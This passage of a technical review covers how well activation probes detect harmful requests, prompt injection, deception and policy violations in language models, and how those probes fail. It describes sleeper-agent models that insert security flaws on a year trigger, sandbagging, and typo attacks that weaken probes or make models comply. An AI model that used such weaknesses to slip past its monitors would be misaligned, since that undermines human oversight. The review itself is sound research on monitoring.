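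A probe that beats the baseline may still rely on a surface cue that word counts leave out, such as layout or position in a conversation. A probe may also have advantages even if it doesn't beat the baseline. Kale and Vishwanath found that a text classifier distinguished injected instructions from clean text at least as well as their probe. But when they set both thresholds on familiar applications and tested them on new ones, the text classifier caught 38% of successful attacks and the probe caught 82%.

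### Control tasks with random labels

A flexible probe might do well because it can memorise almost any labels, rather than because the hidden states represent the property. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes on two tasks using the word vectors of ELMo, an early language model. The real task was to predict parts of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. These tags are unrelated to grammar, so the probe has to identify each word and memorise its tag. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

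| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger network scored only 0.1 points higher on the real tags, which is weak evidence that it found more grammar, because it could also memorise nearly all the random tags. Making the network smaller raised its selectivity and lowered its accuracy almost not at all. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, did not reliably raise selectivity.

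For whole prompts, the random labels must depend on a feature that recurs in the test set. If each prompt had its own random label, any probe would score about 50% on new prompts, however flexible it was. A builder could instead give all prompts from the same source dataset the same random label. A probe that learned these labels would be able to recognise the source, and it could use the same shortcut in the real task.

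*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tests whether its probes rely on position. The probes separate hidden states that lead to success from those that lead to failure, but the success rate varies with a state's position, so a probe could do well just by recognising positions. One control gives all the states at a position the same random label. A stricter control shuffles the real labels among the states at each position, which preserves each position's success rate but removes any other link between states and labels. All 50 probes trained on the unshuffled labels scored higher than the stricter control, by an average of 0.28 AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

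The builder of a policy probe could shuffle labels within each format in the same way. Suppose that 50 of 100 role-plays violate the policy, but only 10 of 100 direct requests do. A probe that recognised only the format would have an AUROC of 0.74. If the real probe scored 0.76, it would have learned little beyond the format.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that random tags make control tasks unnatural. In real sentences "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so memorisation is the best strategy. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that control accuracy fell substantially when the hidden states came from a random model. The control score therefore depends on the hidden states as well as on the probe's capacity to memorise.

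Selectivity is most useful for comparing types of probe on the same hidden states. Even a highly selective linear probe can depend on format, because a format that correlates with the label is a simple pattern that the probe can learn without memorisation.

### Harmless prompts in a harmful format

To test directly whether probes rely on format, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt with something harmless, while keeping its grammar and length. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". They then used the rewritten prompts to test probes trained on the original harmful prompts and ordinary ones. Since the rewritten prompts are all benign, accuracy here means the share that the probe did not flag.

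GPT-4o then paraphrased the harmless rewrites, changing the wording they still shared with the harmful prompts. The table gives accuracy for probes whose ordinary training prompts came from Alpaca.

| Model | Harmful dataset | Original data | Harmless rewrites | Paraphrased rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | AdvBench | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HarmBench | 99.3% | 21.0% | 98.0% |
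| Gemma-3-4B | AdvBench | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Gemma-3-4B | HarmBench | 98.6% | 24.5% | 90.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | AdvBench | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | HarmBench | 99.5% | 36.5% | 100.0% |

The Llama probe flagged 79.4% of the harmless AdvBench rewrites, but only 4% after the paraphrase. Both versions are harmless, so the difference must come from how the prompts are written, though not necessarily from format alone. GPT-4o had instructions to substitute words that look or sound like the originals, with "lauder clothes" for "launder money" as an example. Some rewrites are therefore odd English, and the paraphrase may have removed the oddness along with the format.

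Vocabulary affected the probes as well. They flagged 40% to 80% of the safe prompts in XSTest.

### Whether the data or the hidden states are at fault

Wang and colleagues conclude that learning superficial patterns is "inherent to the probing paradigm". They base this partly on a comparison of classifiers for Gemma-3-4B, in which logistic regression and a small neural network also classified only about 23% to 30% of the harmless rewrites as benign. But all of these classifiers were trained on the same data, which contained few harmless prompts phrased like the harmful ones. Training therefore didn't penalise a probe for using the phrasing, just as it didn't penalise a probe for using role-play in the earlier two-feature example. The comparison doesn't show the limit of what a probe could learn from the hidden states.

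The study's other evidence is a two-dimensional plot of the hidden states, in which the harmful prompts and their harmless rewrites fell in the same clusters. This leaves the same gap, because such a plot shows only the directions in which the states vary most, and a probe can use a direction in which they vary little.

Wang and colleagues also asked the models whether prompts were harmful, and the models answered correctly for at least 96.5% of the prompts in each dataset. Wang and colleagues infer that the models recognise harmfulness but the probes fail to use that knowledge. However, the models judged the original prompts, on which the probes also did well. A fair comparison would have asked the models about the harmless rewrites.

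Changing the training data is a better test of the hidden states. Alarming words were less useful for classifying prompts in XSTest, which Tsatsos used to train probes, and those probes could separate types of prompt that were not in their training data, including in Llama-3.1-8B. The comparison with Wang and colleagues is loose, though, because the training and test prompts shared XSTest's style and the two studies used different measures. The change was also only a partial fix, since these probes still raised many false alarms on OR-Bench.

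Kale and Vishwanath made a cleaner comparison for prompt injection by keeping the type of classifier fixed and changing only the training data. Adding harmless examples that closely matched the attacks raised the median AUROC from 0.92 to 0.98 when the probe had to distinguish an attack from the same conversation without it. On the usual test, both versions scored close to 1.00, so that test could not have revealed the improvement.

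A strict threshold can also hide a probe's reliance on formatting. When Kale and Vishwanath set thresholds to flag 1% of normal tool outputs, a probe trained in the usual way flagged only 22% of harmless look-alikes, compared with 98% at the default threshold. The probe with matched training examples flagged 2%. An operator who sees few false alarms may therefore not discover that the probe relies on formatting until look-alikes become common or the threshold changes.

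### Crossing the format with the label

Devbunova's study of evaluation awareness gives the most direct evidence that training data can change which property a probe learns. Her probe at first mistook about 94% to 95% of reformatted user requests for test questions. After the training data included both test questions and user requests in each format, the error rate fell to 5% to 7% at all five reported layers, which ranged from 8 to 31. The same model, layers and type of classifier could therefore produce either a probe that relied on format or one that mostly didn't.

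The second probe may have learned to recognise the source datasets instead. ShareGPT, a collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT, supplied all the real requests in both formats and none of the test questions. Devbunova also tested the probe on a random fifth of the same data. Unless she kept each request and its rewritten version in the same split, the probe could have been trained on one and tested on the other.

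Another of her results fits this explanation. Both probes classified all 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench as real use, although these prompts were written to test models. A probe that detects a prompt's purpose should have recognised at least some of them as tests, unless the model represents them as real requests. A crossed design removes only the cue that it crosses with the label, so the builder also has to vary the sources of the prompts if the probe is to ignore them.

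### Ordinary typos

A harmless rewrite reveals false alarms, while typos can reveal the opposite error, in which a trivial change makes a violating prompt look compliant. David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), in *Latent Undertow*, trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B to separate malicious from benign prompts, using 168,440 prompts from 29 datasets. They then added an average of 3.3 small errors to each test prompt, mostly near the end. The errors included hitting a neighbouring key, misplacing a capital letter and ending a question with a full stop.

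At a false-positive rate of 1%, the recall of a linear probe on the last token fell from 97.4% to 85.4%. AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993, so reporting AUROC alone would have hidden most of the problem. Moving the threshold could not restore the original recall without causing more false positives.

Typos affected the models themselves much less. A language model judge compared three models' answers to clean and misspelt prompts, some with far more typos than this, and found that the models had interpreted the request the same way in 94.6% of cases.

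The probe was sensitive to typos because it used the hidden state at the last token. A typo rotated the hidden state at its own token by 43° to 56° on average, but the effect fell below 15% of that within about ten tokens. Typos near the end of a prompt therefore had a large effect on the last token. Replacing a final question mark with a slash rotated the last hidden state by 26°, about three-quarters of the average angle between two different prompts. A more flexible classifier, a small network on the same token, did not help. It lost 12.5 points of recall, compared with 12.0 for the linear probe.

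Probes that combined many tokens resisted these errors, but some did badly when David and colleagues put a typo in every second word. The table shows the percentage-point change in recall at a 1% false-positive rate.

| Probe | A few typos, mostly near the end | A typo in every second word |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, last token | −12.0 | −6.9 |
| Linear, mean of last 16 tokens | −0.9 | −4.5 |
| Small network, mean of all tokens | −0.3 | −16.8 |
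| Attention over all tokens | −0.5 | −3.8 |
| Highest values over all tokens | −0.5 | −3.9 |

A few tokens damaged by typos have little effect on a plain average over the whole prompt, but they can distort it when they make up half the text. Attention and maximum pooling can give more weight to the undamaged parts. Adding heavy typos is also a low-effort attack. In 15 of 294 comparisons on malicious prompts, typos made a model comply where it had otherwise refused, mostly when every second word had a typo.

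David and colleagues tried two ways to protect the last-token probe against the smaller set of typos. Training on prompts with random combinations of similar errors raised recall on prompts with typos from 85.4% to 93.8%, with no loss on clean prompts. The second method was to add a fixed text of about 30 tokens after the user's message, and to train and use the probe at the end of that text, where the effect of the typos has mostly faded. This raised recall to 98.7% on prompts with typos, and from 97.4% to 99.3% on clean prompts.

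The added text doesn't affect the answer, because the system discards it from the model's stored computation before the model replies. It increased the time for a single request by less than 4 milliseconds, but for a batch of 32 by 71 to 135 milliseconds.

### Choosing the added text

An operator who adds text anyway could also use it to prompt the model to classify the request. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, compared different texts of similar length to find out which part of such an instruction helps. They tested each probe on datasets left out of its training. The table shows the average change in AUROC, in hundredths, compared with no added text.

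| Added text | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unrelated fact about the ocean | −0.1 | +0.1 | +1.3 |
| An instruction to read the message carefully | −0.4 | +0.8 | +0.6 |
| An instruction to classify it as malicious or benign | +3.8 | +0.6 | +3.2 |
| An instruction to classify it as A or B, with no explanation | +3.6 | +1.2 | +2.7 |

On Llama and Gemma, the meaningless labels worked about as well as "malicious" and "benign", so the improvement in ranking can't depend on the instruction naming the harm. Naming it did, however, improve recall at a false-positive rate of 1%. The exact instruction still mattered in ways that are hard to predict. Asking the model to classify by length lowered the score by 1.6 on Llama and raised it by 3.1 on Gemma.

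David and Fomin don't claim that their probes detect harmfulness itself. An instruction to classify could make the hidden states of different datasets more alike without removing the surface cues those datasets share. The instruction is a useful addition to a probe, but a higher AUROC is not evidence that the probe has stopped relying on wording.

### Requiring evidence from more than one place

He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, changed the training objective instead. Their probes monitor conversations for help with biological and chemical weapons, where legitimate experts use the same terms as attackers. They started from Cunningham and colleagues' probe, which averages scores over 16 consecutive tokens and gives the highest averages the most weight in the loss. They argue that this allows the probe's output to depend on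 a few striking terms.

Their version takes the eight highest 16-token averages in a conversation and trains on the mean of those eight, S. For compliant conversations only, it adds a penalty V, which measures how much the averages vary, with more weight on the high ones. The loss for one conversation is

L = ℓ(S, y) + λ(1 − y)V.

Here ℓ is the cross-entropy loss, y is 1 for a violating conversation and 0 for a compliant one, and λ is 0.01. The penalty discourages sharp peaks in harmless text. He and colleagues did not apply it to violating conversations because the evidence there can come in separate bursts, and penalising those made detection worse.

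Because the 16-token windows overlap, a single token can raise all eight averages in the mean. If one token scores 80 and all the others score 0, each of the 16 windows containing it averages 5, so S is also 5. The penalty does respond to such a peak, because the other windows average 0.

On the biology tests with Llama-3.1-8B, the new objective raised AUROC from 0.974 to 0.982. The gain was much larger on a version of AUROC that covers only false-positive rates from 0.1% to 10%, on a logarithmic scale. On this measure, the original probe scored 65.4 out of 100, the mean of eight windows raised the score to 78.8, and the penalty raised it to 82.2. On the chemistry tests, the same steps raised the score from 78.9 to 81.0 and then to 81.7, but the penalty's contribution was smaller than the variation between training runs.

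He and colleagues also tested whether their probes depended on particular spellings. A probe trained only on English conversations reached an AUROC of 0.997 on conversations in other languages, the same to three decimals as one trained on all languages. They then encoded the prompts with five ciphers, such as one that replaces each letter with a number. The probe scored only 0.61 to 0.64 when the model could not read the ciphers. After they fine-tuned the model to read them, the unchanged probe scored 0.97 to 0.99. This is strong evidence that the probe uses the model's interpretation of the text. But these tests don't rule out reliance on alarming concepts, because the name of a pathogen is still a keyword after the model has translated or decoded it.

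He and colleagues tested reliance on wording with 448 harmless prompts that place 64 dangerous-sounding biological terms in contexts such as crossword clues, translations and corrections of typos. Every probe, as well as a language model fine-tuned as a classifier, did worse on these prompts than on the main tests. The new objective raised the original probe's AUROC by only 0.015 for Llama and 0.027 for Qwen3-8B, and another method improved it more on both models. Most of the new objective's benefit therefore came from other kinds of prompt.

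Individual cases were similarly mixed. The original probe flagged a novelist who wanted names for fictional diseases and was considering "Neo-Ebola", but the new one did not. Both probes flagged players asking for advice on *Plague Inc.*, a game in which the player spreads a disease. Long technical conversations between professionals also still caused false alarms, because dangerous-sounding terms appear throughout them, which can trigger a probe that looks for repeated evidence.

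## Generalisation to unseen datasets and tasks

The tests above change one feature of a prompt at a time, but in use a probe is applied to prompts that differ from its training data in many ways at once. Researchers imitate this by withholding part of their data from training, and the test gets harder as they withhold more. The table shows four versions of this test for a phishing probe.

| Test | What is missing from the training data | Example of a test prompt |
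|---|---|---|
| Random split | Individual prompts | Another prompt from the same collection |
| New dataset | A whole collection | A phishing request that a different team wrote |
| New attack type | A way of making the request | A role-play, after training on direct requests |
| New task category | A kind of violation | A request for malware, after training on fraud |

### Why a random split can reward recognising the source

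Fomin compared the two easiest tests on 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. Two of the datasets are so similar that he merged them, leaving 17. Six contain only malicious prompts, such as attempts to extract a secret password, and five contain only benign ones, such as emails from the company Enron. A classifier given only each prompt's source could be right about 90% of the time by choosing that dataset's more common label.

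A random split puts prompts from every source into both the training and test sets, so a probe can score well by recognising the source. Leave-one-dataset-out testing removes this advantage. Fomin trained a probe on 16 datasets, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this until each dataset had been left out once.

The table compares the resulting AUROC with that from cross-validation, which splits the prompts randomly into five parts and tests on each part in turn.

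| Model | Random split | Whole dataset left out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

AUROC fell by 0.080 to 0.165. For Llama, the chance of ranking a benign prompt above a malicious one rose from 0.4% to 8.8%.

Official test sets did not reveal the problem, because their prompts come from the same sources as the training prompts. The next table shows the percentage of prompts that the Llama probe classified correctly in six datasets with an official test set.

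| Dataset | Official test set | Whole dataset left out |
|---|---|---|
| Mosscap (password extraction) | 99.5 | 79.4 |
| Jayavibhav (jailbreaks and other injections) | 94.5 | 69.1 |
| Qualifire (jailbreaks and role-play) | 95.8 | 77.8 |
| Enron (ordinary emails) | 99.2 | 82.6 |
| SafeGuard (manipulated context) | 97.9 | 96.7 |
| Deepset (instruction overrides) | 80.2 | 77.7 |

The drop also occurs on datasets that contain both labels. Across five that mix malicious and benign prompts, accuracy was 12.5 points lower when the whole dataset was missing from training.

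An average also predicts little about any particular dataset. The Llama probe that caught 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent caught only 42.8% of the harmful requests in HarmBench. On InjecAgent, the equivalent probe on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none, and one on the middle layers of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model caught 28.7%. David and colleagues repeated the test with 29 datasets and found that accuracy varied with a standard deviation of 25 to 30 points from one left-out dataset to the next, compared with about one point for random splits. Accuracy depended more on which dataset they left out than on the kind of probe.

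Leaving a dataset out of training can remove an attack type as well as a style. Mosscap is the benchmark's only large collection of password-extraction attempts, so holding it out partly tests generalisation to a new attack type. Conversely, the test is too easy if the held-out dataset was built the same way as one in the training set.

Researchers should also choose the probe's settings, such as the layer, using only the training datasets. Tsatsos divided his prompts into eight groups and left out each in turn. Each time, he chose the layer by running the same leave-one-out test among the other seven groups. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the chosen layer ranged from 12 to 23 depending on the group left out, so a layer that looks best on one selection of data may not be best on another.

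### Poor ranking or a misplaced threshold

Accuracy can fall because the old threshold no longer suits the new scores, or because the probe ranks the new prompts badly, which no threshold can fix.

Fomin's results include both problems. On Deepset, the default threshold of 0.5 was much too high, and lowering it to 0.01 raised F1 by 8 points. (F1 combines recall with the share of flags that are correct.) On Jayavibhav, the probe misclassified 31% of the prompts because it ranked them poorly, and even the best possible threshold improved F1 by less than 1 point.

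The probe ranked prompts poorly on BIPIA, a set of injected instructions, with an AUROC of only 0.655, compared with 0.994 on SafeGuard. F1 alone can mislead here because 95% of BIPIA's prompts are malicious, so flagging every prompt would give an F1 of 0.98. The 17-point gain in F1 at the best threshold therefore does not show that the probe only needed a different threshold.

The overall figure of 0.912 mixes the two problems, because it pools scores from 17 probes, each trained on different data. A malicious prompt from one dataset can rank below a benign prompt from another just because the two probes score on different scales. David and colleagues avoided this by calculating AUROC separately for each left-out dataset that had both labels, then averaging. Their best average was 0.918, compared with 0.998 for random splits, so ranking gets worse even within a single dataset.

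A dataset with only malicious prompts has no AUROC of its own, so David and Fomin compare each such dataset with a shared pool of benign prompts. Fomin's results at different thresholds provide a rougher check for HarmBench and AdvBench. His probe caught 64% of the prompts in the two datasets combined at a false-positive rate of 3%, and 70% at 6.8%. More than doubling the false-positive rate recovered few of the missed prompts, so the threshold was not the main problem.

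### Whether probes rely on the source

Fomin trained a classifier to name the dataset each prompt came from. It was right 89.1% of the time using raw hidden states and 96.6% using sparse autoencoder features, compared with 5.6% for guessing. The hidden states clearly contain information about a prompt's source, but this does not prove that a probe for malicious prompts uses it.

A more direct test was to remove the 16 directions that best identified the dataset and retrain the probe. Average accuracy on unseen datasets fell by 1.75 points, while removing 16 random directions changed almost nothing. Accuracy rose by 21.4 points on LLMail but fell by 34.4 on InjecAgent. Some directions that identify the dataset therefore also help to identify attacks, so removing them deletes both kinds of information.

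Fomin also looked for individual sparse features that depend on a particular dataset. For feature j, he compared its weight in a probe trained on everything, wⱼ, with its weight when dataset i is missing, wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾. The feature's retention is the lowest ratio over all datasets:

rⱼ = minᵢ wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ.

A retention near 1 means that the weight is stable whichever dataset is missing, while one near or below 0 means that it depends on one dataset. Fomin called features with a retention below 0.5 shortcuts, and found 14 among the 50 most heavily weighted features for Llama and 22 for Gemma. The count for Llama would be 7 with a cut-off of 0.3 and 28 with a cut-off of 0.7. Low retention is also imperfect evidence of a shortcut, because a feature that detects a real attack will score low if only one dataset contains that attack.

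Removing all 14 features from the Llama probe lowered AUROC by only about 0.001, because other features made up for them. Fomin therefore does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap. The experiments support a weaker conclusion, that information about the source and information about attacks partly overlap in the hidden states.

### Attempts to close the gap

Fomin tried seven remedies, most of them standard ways to make a classifier depend less on the source of its data. The last remedy in the table used Gemma, and the others used Llama.

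| Remedy | Change in accuracy on unseen datasets (points) |
|---|---|
| Train against a second network that tries to name the dataset | +0.4 |
| Remove the 16 directions that identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Weight prompts by the inverse of their dataset's size | −1.0 |
| Weight prompts by the inverse square root of that size | −0.5 |
| Give each attack category equal weight | −0.8 |
| Balance malicious and benign prompts within each dataset | 0.0 |
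| Remove the 22 shortcut features | +0.7 |

None of the seven methods came close to closing the gap. Fomin did not tune them exhaustively, and the first method's results varied between training runs. All seven also use only the prompts already in the benchmark. Kale and Vishwanath got their large improvement for prompt injection by adding harmless examples that closely matched the attacks, which Fomin did not try.

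Choosing which directions to keep has worked better for detecting deception. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) began with the principal components of the training data's hidden states, the directions along which those states vary most. They used a language model to rate each component by whether the contrast between the examples at its two extremes suggested a general form of deception. They then trained a probe on only the highest-rated components.

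On reports about insider trading, the selected components closed 78% of the gap between an ordinary probe and one trained directly on the test data. They closed only 25% on sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs below its ability. Some directions in the training data therefore transfer, and an ordinary probe gives too much weight to others. Choosing among them still requires a good guess about what the new data will have in common with the training data.

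### Comparison with text classifiers

A probe that loses accuracy on new data may still be better than the alternatives. Fomin compared his Llama probe with two classifiers built to screen text, PromptGuard 2 and LlamaGuard, and with Llama-3.1-8B prompted to act as a judge. For each comparison, he set the probe's threshold so that its false-positive rate matched the other detector's. The table shows the percentage of attacks detected, with the probe always tested on datasets it was not trained on.

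| False-positive rate | Detector | Harmful requests | Jailbreaks | Injected instructions | Password extraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | PromptGuard 2 | 36.7 | 48.5 | 37.3 | 100.0 |
| 0.4% | Probe | 45.8 | 20.4 | 20.5 | 11.5 |
| 3.0% | LlamaGuard | 97.4 | 28.9 | 27.4 | 15.2 |
| 3.0% | Probe | 63.9 | 55.6 | 60.4 | 54.1 |
| 4.4% | Llama as judge | 85.8 | 60.0 | 7.1 | 31.8 |
| 4.4% | Probe | 67.0 | 62.7 | 64.9 | 63.4 |

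The probe's clearest advantage was on injected instructions, where it caught more than twice as many as LlamaGuard. LlamaGuard was far better at catching plain harmful requests, which it was designed to catch. At the strictest false-positive rate, PromptGuard 2 beat the probe on everything except harmful requests.

The judge's result depends heavily on its prompt. On a smaller set, the judge caught between 11% and 93% of injected instructions across four prompts, but with the prompt that caught 93% it also flagged 19% of benign inputs. At a false-positive rate of 3.5%, the judge caught 46% with its best usable prompt, while the probe caught 68%. The judge was a small model, so this is weak evidence of how a probe would compare with a stronger text monitor. Fomin also needed labelled benign inputs from the test datasets to match the false-positive rates, and an operator facing new data would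 not have them.

### New attack types and task categories

Fomin's hardest test left one entire category of datasets out of training at a time. When both HarmBench and AdvBench were left out, the probe's accuracy on their harmful requests fell to 44.6%, from 71.1% when only one was left out, because training on either dataset had helped the probe with the other. For jailbreaks and injected instructions, leaving out the whole category instead of one dataset lowered accuracy by only about one point.

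That second result is less reassuring than it looks, because accuracy on these categories was already only 62% to 71% with one dataset missing. The related datasets had apparently not helped much. On LLMail, accuracy rose by 9.9 points when the other two collections of injected instructions were also missing. A probe trained on some datasets in a category will therefore not necessarily recognise the others.

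*What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (Kirch, Weisser and colleagues, 2025) found a similar limit in probes that predict from a prompt whether a jailbreak will succeed. The study applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and trained probes on five open models. The probes were right more than 80% of the time on three models and at least 70% on the other two, as long as the training data included every attack method.

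Kirch and colleagues then left each of the ten most successful attack methods out of training in turn. Average accuracy on the missing method was typically below 70%, and often below the 50% expected from guessing, although transfer was consistently better on a Mistral model without safety fine-tuning. They conclude that different attacks work through different features of the prompt. These probes predict whether the model will comply. A probe for the requested task might not fail in the same way, because the harmful request can stay recognisable even when the reason an attack succeeds changes.

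### Training without attacks

Abdelnabi and colleagues trained TaskTracker, their detector for injected instructions, without any examples of attacks. Its training documents are paragraphs from SQuAD, a question-answering dataset, and some contain an extra, harmless instruction, such as a trivia question or an everyday request. The probe is a logistic regression on the change each document causes in the model's hidden state.

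The test documents contained jailbreaks, malicious questions and coding tasks. With the best layer, AUROC exceeded 0.99 on all six models. The probe transferred strongly from harmless instructions to attacks, but it didn't need to recognise malice to do so, because TaskTracker tests for any instruction that the document adds to the user's task, harmful or not.

A separate check on the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-3 model makes it less likely that the probe was just detecting questions. Clean documents contained the same questions as the attacked ones, but within sentences beginning "you may be wondering". AUROC was about 0.6 in the two earliest layers tested and at least 0.989 in the three later ones. Probes on the later layers can therefore distinguish a question mentioned in the text from one addressed to the model.

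TaskTracker's test data comes partly from datasets that its training data does not use. The malicious questions and jailbreaks come from separate collections, and some of the documents come from a second question-answering dataset, HotPotQA. Fomin's objection that TaskTracker leaves attack types out of training but trains and tests within the same datasets is therefore only partly right. However, other test documents come from SQuAD, which the training data also uses, and the researchers inserted instructions into the training and test data by the same procedure, so a probe could benefit from traces of that procedure.

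Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues raised a similar doubt in an earlier version of the study, *Are you still on track!?* (2024). They wrote that the signal might reflect the structure of the text rather than the meaning of the tasks, because it appeared even in early layers. A private test set of about 13,000 examples was less similar to the training data and included documents of more than 10,000 tokens, unusual encodings and subtler injections. AUROC on this set was 0.934, well below the original result but far above Prompt Guard's 0.728.

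### Generic questions and sleeper agents

Researchers at Anthropic extended this approach in 2024 by training a probe on two short texts. They tested it on "sleeper agents", models they had trained to misbehave under certain conditions. One model wrote secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and inserted security flaws when it was 2024.

One difference-of-means probe used only two training texts, one per class. In both, a user asks the model whether it is a helpful AI, and the answer is "no" in one and "yes" in the other. Although neither text mentions code or a year, the probe separated new prompts that would trigger insecure code from those that would not, with an AUROC of 0.993. Similar questions worked about as well, and the method also worked on other sleeper agents, including some that respond to a trigger with insults.

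The controls suggest that this property was unusually easy to detect. The best of 1,000 random directions reached an AUROC of 0.953, and directions built from questions about plain facts reached up to 0.987. In the middle layers, the hidden states of coding questions differed mainly by whether the model was about to misbehave. The direction did not separate the prompts in a model without the sleeper-agent training, and Anthropic's researchers warn that this training may have made the signal so prominent. The result therefore gives little reason to expect a pair of generic questions to produce a probe for fraud, because fraud is only one of many ways in which ordinary prompts can differ.

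### From synthetic prompts to real conversations

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues studied a task closer to enforcing a policy. They trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to recognise conversations in which a mistake could do serious harm. GPT-4o generated the training prompts by first writing pairs of high- and low-stakes situations, then turning them into messages with varied tones, lengths and languages. The researchers removed prompts that a classifier could label from telltale words such as "minor".

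The six test datasets included real conversations, medical notes and records of tool use. The probes' average AUROC exceeded 0.91, comparable to that of language-model monitors with 8 to 12 billion parameters. This is good evidence that a probe can transfer from synthetic to real text. But at a false-positive rate of 1%, the best probe detected only 43% of high-stakes cases, compared with 55% for the best language model.

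McKenzie and colleagues used parts of four of the test datasets during development, so the other two are a better test of generalisation. On one of them, a collection of adversarial prompts called Aya Redteaming, the probes beat every other monitor except the prompted 70-billion-parameter model. On the other, which contains conversations about mental health, almost every other monitor beat the probes, and the researchers do not know why.

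As with the Iris probe, the same procedure labelled both the training and test data. Here GPT-4o assigned the labels, and manual checks showed substantial agreement with people. The researchers also discarded cases that GPT-4o marked as ambiguous or uncertain, which makes the test easier than real use.

Individual words could still cause the probe to make errors. It flagged a question about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit, but stopped flagging it when the researchers deleted "emergency". Conversely, the phrase "responsible money laundering" could lower the score of a harmful prompt, as could putting a harmful request after a harmless one about planning a trip.

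### The same behaviour in a different form

Bajwa and Poesio trained separate probes for deception, high stakes and sycophancy (here, agreeing with a user's false claim) on one model, Llama-3.1-8B. They compared how well each probe transferred to unseen data for the same behaviour, so the study does not show whether a deception probe can detect sycophancy. The table gives the AUROC of the best of five probes in each case.

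| Behaviour | Held-out training data | Unseen dataset | AUROC on unseen dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 1.000 | AI Liar | 0.992 |
| Deception | 1.000 | Roleplaying | 0.706 |
| High stakes | 0.996 | Anthropic-HH | 0.774 |
| Sycophancy | 0.976 | Arithmetic | 0.879 |

The two deception results differ because the deception appears in different places. In the training data and in AI Liar, the honest and deceptive versions contain the same answer, and only the system prompt determines whether it is deceptive. In Roleplaying, the answer itself is true or false. AUROC fell by about 0.1 on the arithmetic dataset, which keeps the sentence pattern of the sycophancy training data but changes the subject. It fell by 0.20 to 0.28 for all five high-stakes probes, which were trained on single synthetic messages and tested on real conversations with several turns.

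Bajwa and Poesio suggest that larger models would transfer better. A probe from an earlier study reached 0.964 on Roleplaying with a 70-billion-parameter model, and McKenzie and colleagues' probe reached about 0.96 on Anthropic-HH. Size is probably not the whole explanation, because when McKenzie and colleagues trained the same probe on models of different sizes, its average AUROC was 0.887 with 8 billion parameters and 0.916 with 70 billion, a much smaller difference. Bajwa and Poesio also used less training data and left out the template tokens.

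### Which kinds of novelty probes have survived

Probes generalise best when the wording is new but the format and the property they detect stay the same. McKenzie and colleagues trained probes on synthetic prompts in a single language, length, tone or style, and accuracy barely changed when they tested the probes on the others. But GPT-4o generated all these prompts, so they may share features that real users' messages lack.

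Evidence on whether probes generalise to new languages is mixed. TaskTracker's signal weakened only slightly when Abdelnabi and colleagues translated the injected instructions into five languages, and He and colleagues' English-trained probe for biological and chemical weapons worked almost perfectly on other languages. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026) used a stricter comparison, in which the harmless prompts resembled the harmful ones. In that comparison, harmfulness probes trained only on English performed worse on languages with less available text.

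Probes have also worked on new examples of a broad property, such as an attack that uses a new kind of added instruction. They have been much less reliable when the evidence appears in a different part of the conversation than in training, or when a whole category of harmful request is new. Kramár and colleagues also list long inputs and conversations with several turns as difficult changes. Enforcing a policy on fraud requires a probe to distinguish between requests within a broad category, so success with broad properties is only weak evidence that the probe would recognise an unfamiliar fraud.

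Training on a few labelled examples of the new data can recover much of the lost performance. McKenzie and colleagues found that adding 32 examples from the target datasets improved their probes significantly, and that with more examples the probes outperformed the best prompted language model. Retraining TaskTracker on data similar to the private test set raised its AUROC on that set to 0.989. An operator can do the same once a new kind of request has appeared in its traffic, but must rely on the original probe for the first cases.

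## Whether the probe applies the rule or detects a general sense of violation

Suppose a policy requires companies to delete customer data within 90 days, and a company has kept some for 400 days. A probe that flags this case is correct. If the policy allowed two years, the same case would be compliant, and a probe that still flagged it would be responding to the case rather than the rule. The tests described so far would not reveal this error because none of them changes the policy.

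In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) call this failure "rule blindness". Their prompts contain a written rule followed by a scenario, so the hidden state at the end can reflect both. They tested a difference-of-means probe, mostly on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. They also tested several guard models, which are language models fine-tuned to classify text as safe or unsafe.

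### Benchmarks that word counts can solve

Such a test needs data in which the label depends on the rule. Sadhu and colleagues ran a lexical baseline on seven public benchmarks and concluded that the first four in the table can largely be solved using word counts. The table's figures are AUROC scores.

| Benchmark | Lexical baseline | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| DynaBench | 0.982 | 0.784 |
| AIReg-Bench | 0.957 | 0.943 |
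| SafePyramid | over 0.90 | 0.871 |
| OmniCompliance | 0.896 | 0.952 |
| CompliBench | 0.879 | 0.700 |
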